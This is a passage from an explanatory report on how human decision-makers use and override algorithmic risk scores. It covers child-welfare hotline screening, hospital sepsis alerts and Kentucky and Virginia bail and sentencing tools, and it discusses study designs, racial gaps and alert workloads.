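Part of this gap may come from differences in the cases. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave complex reports to experienced staff, and a score built from old records wouldn't necessarily capture that complexity. Supervisors also make the final decision and may give more weight to a recommendation from someone they have known for years. The study can't show which group was right. Senior workers may recognise dangers that others miss, or they may have become too cautious after years of seeing bad outcomes.

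Junior workers also followed the score slightly more closely, at 1.1 percentage points for each extra point. As senior staff retire, a county could investigate fewer families and rely more on the model without changing its software or policy.

### Black and white children

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if Allegheny had relied on its tool alone, screening in every child with a score of 15 or more. They used corrected scores for reports from August 2016 to May 2018 and left out cases in which staff had no choice.

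| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

The workers' decisions produced less than half the gap that the tool alone would have produced. The tool's gap is among its widest at the cut-off of 15, but the workers' gap was narrower than the tool's at every cut-off tested from 10 upwards. This is good evidence against letting the tool decide by itself, which the county says it has never done.

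It is weaker evidence that adding the tool made screening more equal. The gap was only 2.3 points wider before the launch than after, and even that difference depends on how the researchers counted. Fogliato and colleagues counted reports instead of children and compared reports involving a Black child with all others. They found a 9-point gap both before and after the launch, and a 15-point gap for the tool alone. A smaller gap isn't automatically fairer, since children in one group may face more danger. But neither study suggests that the tool widened the gap.

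Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call workers and four supervisors in July 2021 to learn how workers had narrowed the tool's racial gap. Nine of the thirteen said the tool scored families with long public records too high and those without them too low. The county's data includes families' visits to public clinics but not therapy they pay for privately. Black families in the county tend to have more of these public records, so a worker who discounts them will narrow the racial gap even without thinking about race. Some workers said they did take race into account, by allowing for callers who were quicker to report Black parents.

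In one case, a judge asked the county to look into the family of a boy who was already in custody. The family had used public mental health services more than 50 times, and the tool gave the family the maximum score of 20. The call worker wanted to screen the report out because an investigation would do nothing for a child who was no longer at home. Another report accused a mother of withholding her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool recommended screening it out, but the worker planned to screen it in because the allegation was serious and similar to an earlier one.

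Both overrides rest on facts that the model either lacked or weighed badly. Their accuracy is also hard to measure. The tool predicts foster care and repeat reports better than the workers do, but workers said they were judging whether a child was safe now. An override can therefore count as an error in a test of the model and still be the right decision. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the table, when the county was using a later version of the tool, so they offer only a plausible explanation of the earlier figures.

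### Scores in the morning only

Screening teams in the western county met in the morning and the afternoon, but only the morning teams could see the score because of a limitation in the county's computer system. This difference made it possible to measure what a score adds to human judgment. Haim and Vaithianathan collected about 130,000 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each covering one child in one report.

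They describe their method as difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose that morning teams screened in 46% of low-risk reports before the launch and 40% after it, while afternoon teams went from 44% to 43%. The morning rate fell by 6 points and the afternoon rate by 1, so the estimated effect of the score would be a 5-point fall. This estimate assumes that, without the score, both rates would have changed by the same amount.

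The main regressions use far fewer than 130,000 records. The estimates for having the score available are based on about 22,800 records, and those for teams that actually used it are based on 6,845. The figures below come from the regressions with the most adjustments and show the implied percentage-point change in screen-in rates.

| Risk category | Score available | Score used |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 | −1.8 |
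| Low | −4.0 | −9.1 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −8.6 |
| High | +4.8 | −4.2 |
| Very high | +1.6 | −1.7 |

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that the score modestly reduced screening in for low-risk reports and had no such effect on riskier ones. The table gives this some support, but the estimates are imprecise. Neither figure for very-low-risk reports is distinguishable from zero. The larger falls for low and medium risk in the right-hand column differ from the very-low-risk figure only at a lenient level of significance. Facilitators also chose when to consult the score, so that column may partly reflect their choice of reports.

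The paper also says that the score moved families towards an informal assessment, the less intrusive of the county's two responses, but its regressions don't support this well. With all adjustments included, teams that used the score were about 8 percentage points less likely to send a low-risk report to informal assessment, and only about 1 point less likely to order a formal investigation.

A more basic problem with the design is that, as the authors acknowledge in their discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps prevented them from separating morning and afternoon sessions throughout the period and made a difference-in-differences estimate impossible. This contradicts the abstract. After the launch, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was 11 in both. The score may have reduced screening in if the morning rate had always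 been 15 percentage points higher before the launch, or increased it if the two rates had been equal. Adjusting for supervisors and dates helps, but it can't replace the missing comparison with the period before the launch.

The effects were strongest in the early months and then faded, even though facilitators consulted the score more often over time. Staff may have learned what the score had to teach them or stopped giving it weight, or the model may have become less accurate after the pandemic. A county can't tell which of these happened by counting how often people open the dashboard.

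### Trials and studies of many counties

A randomised trial avoids the problem with the timestamps because it randomises which reports come with a score. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran one with 4,681 cases at the screening stage, in a setting that Haim and Vaithianathan call similar to theirs. Giving workers the tool reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21%. It also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children, and hospital admissions linked to maltreatment fell most among disadvantaged groups.

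This is the best evidence so far that a hotline score can protect children while people still make the final decisions. Hospitals record injuries independently of the agency, whereas foster care placements and repeat investigations depend partly on the agency's own habits. But hospital admissions for injuries are presumably uncommon in a trial of this size, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 21%.

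Other studies concern the investigation stage, after staff have screened a report in. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, randomised 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. When supervisors saw a score, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and racial disparities did not widen. Some of that fall could be due to the placements, since a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents callers would have reported.

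Parker and colleagues' 2022 evaluation of Rapid Safety Feedback, *Examining the effects of the Eckerd rapid safety feedback process*, was also about investigations. It mainly tested the extra review, while the Northampton trial tested the score. This difference may be one reason only the Northampton trial found a benefit.

According to Haim and Vaithianathan, Parker and colleagues also found opposite results in different counties of the same state, with investigations of poorer families increasing in some and disparities narrowing in others. This would be highly relevant because the counties shared a programme and a state agency. However, the evaluation's abstract gives only the statewide result, so the contrast needs some caution.

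Martin Eiermann's 2024 study covered 121 counties across the country, again at the investigation stage. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, risk models had no clear effect on later maltreatment assessments, and racial gaps narrowed, but interventions may have increased for children in poor families. Eiermann used county totals, which can show whether outcomes changed after a county adopted a model but not how individual reviewers used the scores.

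### Why the counties may differ

One possible reason is that the tools' scores can mean different things. A 15 in Allegheny could mean a high chance of another report, while a 15 in the western county always refers to removal from home. The populations and laws differ too. About 40% of Allegheny's reports concerned Black children, compared with 17% of the children in the western data, where race was missing for 44%. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate allegations of abuse, so the Allegheny studies mostly cover neglect and other less clear-cut concerns.

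Allegheny's mandatory-label rule can't fully explain why screening changed more there than in the western county, which had no such label. After the launch in Allegheny, the screen-in rate rose from 65% to 77% for reports that qualified for the label on their correct scores, and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff screened in qualifying reports at about the same rate even when the fault had hidden the label. The tool's arrival may have led staff to pay more attention to a family's history, whatever appeared on the screen.

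The evidence on staff is more direct, because Allegheny's senior and junior workers used the same tool under the same rules and served the same population. The 6-point difference between them is larger than most of the western county's estimates of the effect of making a score available. Differences in staffing could therefore plausibly explain much of the variation between counties, though no study has measured how much.

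Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could screen in high-risk reports by default unless the team gives reasons for an override. This would make the western county's routine more like Allegheny's. It would also give more influence to a model that uses no information about the current allegation, so it would be wise for the county to test the rule first in a random half of its meetings. The trial would change only the routine and keep the score, staff and families the same, which none of the hotline studies has done.

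## Sepsis alerts: who answers them in different hospitals

A sepsis alert may be the first reason anyone in a hospital has to worry about a patient, whereas hotline staff already have a report to consider when they see a risk score. Hospital managers must therefore decide who responds to the alert. Some send it to the treating doctor, some to the bedside nurse, and others to a nurse elsewhere in the building who has never met the patient.

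Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. *Alert to Action* cites an official estimate that it kills 270,000 Americans a year. Treatment includes antibiotics, intravenous fluids and blood tests, which hospitals group into a "bundle" that staff should complete within a set time. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, mortality rises by 4% with each hour that treatment is delayed.

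Doctors have no definitive test for sepsis, and its early signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate, are common in other illnesses. Many hospitals therefore run a model that repeatedly scans medical records and flags patients who may be developing sepsis. A false alarm takes up staff time and can lead a doctor to prescribe unnecessary antibiotics.

### Why most alerts are false

Most patients don't have sepsis, so even a model that rarely flags a patient without it will produce more false alarms than true ones. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model at four US health systems. Epic, which sells electronic record software to hospitals, reported that 731 hospitals were using this version by August 2025. The table converts the published rates into approximate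 numbers per 1,000 patients, with each site's threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory Healthcare | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score (0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alarms | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| Share of flags that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

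Michigan's staff would have to review nearly four times as many flags per 1,000 patients as MetroHealth's. This may be partly because Michigan's patients stayed longer. The model scored a typical patient there 93 times, compared with 11 times at MetroHealth, which gave it more chances to raise a false alarm. Each system had also tuned the model on its own past records, so a score of 30 means different things in different places. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, it would catch far fewer than 60% of its cases.

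The usual measure of such a model is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The four systems ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, with MetroHealth the highest. But a hospital can't work out its reviewers' workload from the AUROC alone. Four in five of MetroHealth's flags were false because so few of its patients had sepsis.

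When the model was right, its flag typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. That is enough time to help a patient if somebody responds. Wong and colleagues did not study who responded or whether patients did better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review published in July 2026, found that research does not consistently address who should receive an alert. The fullest accounts of staffing describe hospitals between 2018 and 2023, and some of those hospitals may work differently now.

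### Duke: a nurse between the model and the doctor

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced a model called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. Every hour, the model estimates each patient's chance of meeting Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A tablet app shows the result as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the criteria, while red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk.

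Nurses on the rapid-response team watch these cards for the whole emergency department from elsewhere in the hospital. When a black or red card appears, a nurse reads the patient's chart and phones the senior emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient probably has sepsis, the nurse keeps checking until staff have ordered and completed every part of the treatment bundle.

For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven of the doctors in early 2019. The nurses had trained in person, whereas the doctors had heard about the programme at meetings and by email. Some doctors didn't know who was calling or why. One nurse recalled being asked whether the call was about a lawsuit, because doctors feared a malpractice claim if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis.

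The nurses had to work out for themselves how to make these calls. They grouped patients from the same area into one call, avoided shift changes and asked whether it was a good time to talk. Some mentioned a detail from the chart, such as a cough or a test already ordered, to show that they had read it. None of this was part of the model, so a hospital that bought only the software would have to develop these practices itself.

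Even a persuasive nurse had little power, and acted more like a well-informed colleague offering a second opinion than a reviewer who could override a decision. One nurse told Sandhu that she didn't argue with a doctor who wasn't worried about sepsis, because the doctor had seen the patient while she had only looked at a screen. Nurses also couldn't explain a score when doctors asked about it, because it came without reasons.

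Doctors said that human callers got their attention in a way that automatic alerts did not. They also found the calls disruptive, especially when they learned nothing new. One complained that whenever he ordered blood cultures, a call followed an hour later. His account is plausible, because the definition of sepsis used in a later test of the model includes an order for a blood culture. A doctor who orders one already suspects infection, and the order itself counts toward the outcome that the model predicts.

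The original Epic model seems to have had the same weakness. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites research in which the model's reported success rate fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture. An alert that depends on a doctor already suspecting sepsis will look accurate in a test but be of little use to that doctor.

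Duke later stopped requiring calls about patients whom a doctor had already begun treating or for whom a doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis. A harder problem was that nurses sometimes waited for more test results before calling. This shortened the early warning the model gave, though it may have spared doctors some false alarms. Sandhu treats the waiting as a delay to reduce through training or a better routine.

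The interviews are good evidence of what the job involves, but they can't show whether the work saved lives. Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped design the programme, and several of Sandhu's co-authors are named inventors of the model, which Duke licensed to the company Cohere Med.

### The same model in Ohio

Duke's emergency doctors thought they were the wrong audience for Sepsis Watch because they saw sepsis constantly. They expected it to help more in community hospitals with fewer resources. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues ran Duke's model on the records of 205,005 visits made in 2020 and 2021 to the four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community system in Ohio. The model ranked patients well at every site, with AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960.

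The Summa study tested the model on old records, so no one answered an alert and no patient's treatment changed. Valan and colleagues counted the alerts that would have gone to "either a charge nurse or rapid response team" without specifying which, although that choice mattered a great deal at Duke. A charge nurse runs a shift in one department and already has many other duties, while Duke's nurses had a separate role with its own training. The study therefore supports using the model at a new site but provides no evidence about reproducing the nurse's role there.

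It also leaves the workload uncertain. With the threshold set so that one alert in five is right, the paper gives Summa's largest emergency department an average of 7 alerts a day in one passage and 29 in another. If the chart review and telephone call for each alert took 15 minutes in total, 7 alerts would take under two hours and 29 would take more than seven hours. At a much lower threshold, the department would get 147 alerts a day, and staff would have to check about 47 to find each true case.

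The four departments would also need different thresholds. The one with the highest AUROC, a small standalone site, would catch only 27% of its sepsis cases if Summa required one alert in five to be right. The largest would catch 76% under the same rule. Valan and colleagues recommend a silent trial before launch, in which clinicians check the alerts without acting on them. This would help Summa choose thresholds, but it wouldn't show how doctors react when a nurse calls. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere Med, so independent researchers should ideally run the next test.

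### Johns Hopkins: the treating clinician decides

Johns Hopkins sends sepsis alerts to clinicians without an intermediary. Its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) puts an icon beside the patient's name in the electronic record. The doctor, or another clinician with similar authority, can open it to see why the model raised the alert and then record whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse may look first and pass on a worrying case. The system doesn't use pop-ups, and clinicians can ignore the icon. At one 285-bed community hospital, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, TREWS replaced an alert that popped up whenever a patient met a few simple criteria.

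*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) followed the use of this sepsis alert system at five hospitals from April 2018 to March 2020. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 53% of the 31,591 alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. In earlier studies of alert systems, clinicians had typically responded to between 6% and 45% of alerts. Henry and colleagues also checked the records afterwards to see which patients met their criteria for sepsis, and their figures show how clinicians' judgments compared with the results.

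| Clinician's judgment | Met sepsis criteria | Did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the alert | 5,388 | 5,256 |
| Dismissed the alert | 2,215 | 15,384 |

Of the alerts that clinicians judged, 27% concerned patients with sepsis, compared with 51% of those they confirmed. Their review therefore removed most of the false alarms, as Site A's did in the benefits example, but they also dismissed 29% of the true cases.

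Both figures need some caution. Clinicians had to say whether a patient had sepsis at that moment, so some dismissals may have been correct at the time. The later criteria also relied partly on orders that showed a doctor suspected infection, so a doctor who confirmed an alert and ordered tests made it more likely that the patient would count as a true case.

After allowing for differences between patients, Henry and colleagues found that clinicians were about 20% more likely to dismiss an alert about a patient with sepsis during the evening or night shift. They suggest that busy staff may have seen dismissal as the quicker option. Review within a single hospital could therefore be more careful in the morning than at night. Emergency clinicians and those who had recently answered another alert were less likely to dismiss alerts about patients with sepsis.

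Hopkins worked hard to repeat the human side of the TREWS rollout at each hospital. Educators met clinicians and agreed how the alert would fit into their work, and a small group tried it before the full launch. Afterwards, weekly emails reported how staff in each unit were using it. The model's settings were the same everywhere, but Hopkins adjusted the alert threshold so that the model would have caught 80% of each hospital's past cases. Henry and colleagues report adoption for the five hospitals together, so it could have been much higher at some than at others.

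They argue against relying on dedicated staff, as Duke does, because a hospital that wants alerts for several conditions would have to keep adding staff. Sandhu would answer that a small team sees enough cases to become expert and keeps poor alerts from reaching everyone else. Both are right about their own hospitals. Dedicated nurses are easier to justify when most alerts are false or doctors have stopped reading them than when alerts are few and treating clinicians already answer most of them.

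### Earlier treatment and deaths

For patients with sepsis, the typical wait for an antibiotic order was 1.85 hours shorter when a clinician confirmed the TREWS alert within three hours than when the clinician dismissed it or didn't answer in time. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that in a later study of 6,877 patients at the five hospitals, prompt confirmation was associated with an 18.7% relative reduction in mortality, or 3.3 percentage points, after adjustment for differences between patients.

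Nobody assigned patients at random to a fast or slow response, although Mirugwe calls this study a trial. Doctors confirm an alert quickly when the signs are clear, and would probably treat such patients quickly without it. Henry and colleagues found that doctors were 46% more likely to dismiss an alert incorrectly when the patient was severely ill, and 28% more likely when the patient lacked typical symptoms. Such patients may be more likely to die whatever the doctor does about the alert. Statistical adjustment can reduce this problem, but only for features that the records capture.

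The comparison also leaves out patients at hospitals without TREWS, so it suggests that a prompt answer is better than a late one but does not show that installing the system reduces deaths. The developers had a financial stake in a favourable result too. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded Bayesian Health, which licenses the technology, and she, Katharine Henry and the university are entitled to a share of the revenue.

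Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California offer a better comparison, although their Advance Alert Monitor predicts deterioration from any cause, not just sepsis, up to 12 hours ahead. Nurses at a central office read the alerts and charts for many hospitals, then call a rapid-response nurse on site, who examines the patient and speaks to the doctor. Duke's telephone calls don't include this examination by a nurse.

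Escobar and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 on the staggered launch of an alert programme at 19 Kaiser hospitals. Patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days if their hospital had already started the programme. This comparison includes patients whose alerts staff handled badly, so it avoids the main weakness of the TREWS result. However, it measures only the combined effect of the model, the nurses and the hospital routine.

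Randomised evidence is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review from August 2025, found that only three of 11 studies had measured what happened to patients or their care after a hospital began using alerts. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under usual care. The gain in speed was real but modest. Because the trial compared an alert with no alert, it offers little help to a hospital deciding whether a remote nurse or the treating doctor should respond to alerts.

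### Bedside nurses and alert fatigue

Other hospitals send the alert to the patient's own nurse, who is expected to tell the doctor. One system of 34 hospitals in Arizona, Nevada and California has used the same sepsis application, made by the software company SAS, since 2016. Nurses are supposed to notify the doctor within 60 minutes. *System-Wide Evaluation of a Sepsis Bio-Surveillance Alert Application*, a nursing doctorate project by Shields, reports that the share of alerts nurses passed on ranged from 19% at one hospital to 81% at another.

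Shields surveyed nurses to find out why. Most said they almost always notified the doctor. Of the 23 who did so less often, two-thirds had received a negative reaction when they notified the doctor, and almost 40% felt they had too little training. Almost half doubted that the alert improved care. These are useful clues, but the sample is small and each hospital's chief nurse chose who received the survey. Hospitals that sent no replies also tended to have lower notification rates, so the survey may have missed the places with the worst problems.

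Completing the treatment bundle was associated with significantly lower mortality, but higher notification rates were not. This makes sense because a message to a doctor can help only if the doctor then treats the patient. Some doctors may also have started treatment before the nurse called. A hospital that judged its alert system by how often nurses called doctors could therefore reach its target without helping many patients.

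A low rate can be a good sign if nurses are allowed to filter alerts. In the emergency departments described in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses receive the alerts and decide which ones the doctor needs to know about. They passed on about 55%. The hospital chose nurses because they open patients' charts often, while an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients and not see an alert for hours. Mortality fell after the launch, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could have contributed. The 55% isn't comparable with the figures from the 34 hospitals, where nurses were supposed to pass on every alert.

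All these arrangements are vulnerable to alert fatigue, and the alert load can change quickly, as it did early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from the original Epic model three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients flagged each day rose from 9% to 21%.

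The University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Nurses had more alerts to answer during a crisis, and many of the alerts led to routines designed for bacterial infections rather than a new virus. The number of alerts may have risen because hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker, rather than because the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Someone at Michigan had the authority to stop the alerts within weeks, which no individual reviewer could have done.

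The original model also performed poorly in ordinary times. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a test on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Mirugwe reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged just 13% of the model's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both workload and the model. The second version did better at all four sites in the 2026 test, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first in August 2025.

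Hospitals can reduce the alert load without a new model. They can raise the threshold, though they will then miss more cases, or silence repeat alerts about a patient for several hours. They can also replace pop-ups with icons, as Hopkins did, or pay nurses to filter the alerts, as Duke did. Paying nurses costs more, but only that measure adds a person with time to read the chart.

### Three English hospital trusts

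*Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (Lazzarino, 2024) also points to the value of having someone available. The study covered three trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. Researchers interviewed 22 nurses and senior doctors between November 2022 and July 2023 and watched staff at work in two of the trusts. The alerts used scoring rules rather than machine learning, but the question of who should respond was the same.

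| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Icon that changes colour | Pop-up and icon | Pop-up and icon |
| Support team | Outreach nurses, day and night | Sepsis team, office hours | Outreach nurses, day and night |
| How staff used alerts | Generally acted on them, with some needless referrals | Sometimes couldn't respond in time | Generally used them well |

Sites 2 and 3 make the most useful comparison because they used the same record software, which staff at both found awkward. Site 3 had learned to cut back on pop-ups and had held weekly meetings where staff of all ranks discussed how the alert should work. Site 2 had also invested in sepsis training, but its support team had two nurses with less than a year in the job. Emergency staff didn't always know what the team was for, and the nurses sometimes felt that colleagues saw them as interfering. Duke's nurses had faced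 similar suspicion when they began calling.

Lazzarino thinks that round-the-clock teams helped Sites 1 and 3. This is reasonable, but the trusts differed in too many ways to isolate the teams' effect. The study did not measure accuracy or deaths. It also included no junior doctors, although interviewees thought that less experienced staff gained most from alerts. Senior intensive care staff found the alerts less useful because they already watched their patients closely.

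Response times are hard to compare because electronic records may not show when treatment actually happened. A doctor at Site 2 described a case in which a nurse's notes said that a patient had received antibiotics, but the electronic record showed a doctor prescribing them about an hour later and a nurse giving them one minute after that. Staff had apparently treated the patient first and completed the record afterwards. An auditor who relied on the electronic times would have counted this as a late response, so a hospital where staff treat patients before updating the record could look slower than one where they update it first.

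## Risk scores in court: judges who use the same tool differently

Judges have far more authority to reject a model's advice than a nurse who answers a sepsis alert, and they are legally expected to treat similar people alike. If formal qualification made human review uniform, judges should use a risk score in similar ways. This can be tested in Kentucky, where a state law in 2011 required judges in every county to consider the same score soon after an arrest.

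At a bail hearing, the defendant has not yet been convicted of the charges. The judge can release them without payment or set money bail, a sum they must post before leaving jail. The legal aim is to choose the lightest conditions that will protect the public and bring the defendant back to court. Defendants who can't raise the money stay in jail, so for them bail can have the same effect as a detention order.

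### How Kentucky's score reached the judge

A court pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, looked up their record and filled in a checklist. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) lists the points for each item. A new charge while another case was pending added 7, more than any other item. Earlier misdemeanour convictions, a drug or alcohol problem, and the lack of a verified local address each added 2. An earlier felony conviction added only 1. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

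A hypothetical defendant with a pending case, misdemeanour convictions, a drug problem and no verified address would score 13 points, or moderate risk. One past missed court date for a traffic offence would raise the total to 14, or high risk. The officer telephoned the judge with the facts of the arrest and the risk level but not the points, so the judge could not tell a 13 from a 6. The judge then had a few minutes to decide.

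Kentucky had used scores of this kind since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. The 2011 law required judges to consider them. It also made release without money bail the default for everyone at low or moderate risk. Albright calculates in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that the default covered 90% of cases, whereas judges had previously given such terms in only 32%. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a few words were enough. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

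### A small effect that faded

In a 2018 study, the law professor Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law. The Intercept (2020) reports that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

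The law had less effect on how many defendants left jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, found that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its old level within a couple of years. The rate would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the default. The early rise in releases without bail was larger, presumably because many of those defendants would otherwise have paid bail and been released anyway.

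A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of the default or anything else that changed in Kentucky's courts. The fading is also hard to interpret. Judges may well have returned to old habits, but the state also switched to a different scoring system in July 2013.

Kentucky's judges also differed widely from one another. The median judge released low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail 37% of the time, but some judges did so in more than 70% of these cases and others almost never. Caseloads vary between counties, but probably not enough to explain such a wide range among defendants the tool rated low or moderate risk.

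### The default as protection for the judge

Albright's 2025 paper separates the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction by looking at defendants close to the high-risk line. After the law, those just below the line were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Part of that gap arose because judges heard the word "high" for defendants above the line and "moderate" for those below, and because defendants just above it more often had a felony record. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.1 points, so subtracting the earlier gap leaves 7.6 points for the recommendation.

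That figure is slightly too high, because judges apparently hadn't consulted the risk level in about one case in five before the law required it. Adjusting for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases. The earlier gap comes from only three months of data, so the exact size is uncertain.

The recommendation had an effect even though it gave judges no information about the defendant beyond the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it changed who would take the blame, because a judge who released a defendant on the recommended terms could point to the legislature if the defendant then committed a crime. The results fit this account, though the study doesn't measure blame directly. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, notes that a score can also undermine the legitimacy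 of the officials who use it if it misrepresents risk. A judge who distrusts the tool may therefore see little protection in following it.

### Black and white defendants

If Kentucky had applied the default automatically, 91.5% of Black defendants and 94.8% of white defendants would have avoided money bail, a gap of 3.3 percentage points. Albright found that 36.7% of Black defendants and 46% of white defendants actually avoided it after the law, a gap of 9.3 points. In Allegheny County, by contrast, call workers' decisions produced a smaller racial gap than the hotline tool would have produced alone.

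A gap like Kentucky's can widen even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. In a hypothetical example, two judges each hear 100 cases. Judge A has 10 Black and 90 white defendants and responds to the new default by granting lenient bail 20 percentage points more often. Judge B has 50 Black and 50 white defendants and grants it 5 points more often. Across both courts, the rate of lenient bail rises by about 15 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants.

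Judges in Kentucky also responded differently to the same tool. Albright (2019) analyzed 383,080 bail decisions about male defendants by 563 judges and found that judges in whiter counties responded more strongly to the default. Among low-risk defendants, differences between judges explained most of the increase in the racial gap.

Among moderate-risk defendants, differences between judges did not explain the racial gap. It remained when Albright compared decisions by the same judge in the same month and adjusted for the charges and the defendant's record. One possible explanation is that judges interpret the same risk level differently depending on the defendant's race. Judges may also have heard information by telephone that the data don't include, but to explain the gap, that information would have to make Black defendants look riskier and affect decisions only after the law took effect.

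In later slides, Albright examines why some judges responded less. Lenient bail rose by 15 percentage points on average, but the increase was 3.8 points smaller for a judge whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher. This pattern remained after adjustment for the judge's race, gender and years on the bench, how contested local elections were, and the county's crime rate. Albright suggests that the default gives judges less political protection in some counties than in others, which is plausible but hard to test with court records.

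### Sentencing in Virginia

In 2002 Virginia adopted a risk score statewide for use at sentencing, to identify the 25% of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. The score applied to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. Diversion usually meant probation or another community sentence, but for someone facing prison it could also mean a shorter term in a local jail.

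Stevenson and Doleac's figures show much the same result in the two states.

| | Kentucky | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Bail | Sentence |
| Predicted change if judges always followed the tool | Release rate up 37 percentage points | Diversion rate up by as much as 25% |
| Actual change | 63% to 67%, then a fall | 34% to 33% |
| How often the median judge followed a lenient recommendation | 37% | About 40% |
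| Range between judges | Almost never to over 70% | About 20% to almost 70% |
| How judges keep their posts | Elections | Reappointment by the legislature |

The predictions failed because they treated recommendations as decisions. A forecast for a third state would need to estimate how often its judges will agree with the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac think incentives explain much of the resistance. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime, but they rarely notice when a judge jails someone who would have been harmless. New Jersey's jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included a risk score. Governors appoint the state's judges, and two of those governors had championed the reform. The comparison offers some support for the incentive explanation, but New Jersey changed much else besides introducing the score, so the comparison can't isolate the effect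 of how judges get their jobs.

Local resources may matter too, since some Virginia judges might have wanted to divert more people but had nowhere to send them. Diversion rates for low-risk offenders ranged from 15% to 72% across counties, with no regional pattern and little relation to population density. Even many of the most populous counties, where one would expect more programmes, had low rates.

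A risk score can have a larger effect than it did in these two states. Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018), in *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, compared people booked just before and just after a large Texas county adopted one. After adoption, the county released more defendants without money bail and detained fewer, and most of the change seems to have been among poor defendants. Violent reoffending before trial did not increase, although non-violent reoffending may have risen slightly. The study, published in the *Journal of Human Resources* in September 2025, measures the change around the launch date, so it can't show whether the effect lasted longer than Kentucky's.

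### Do judges' overrides improve on the algorithm?

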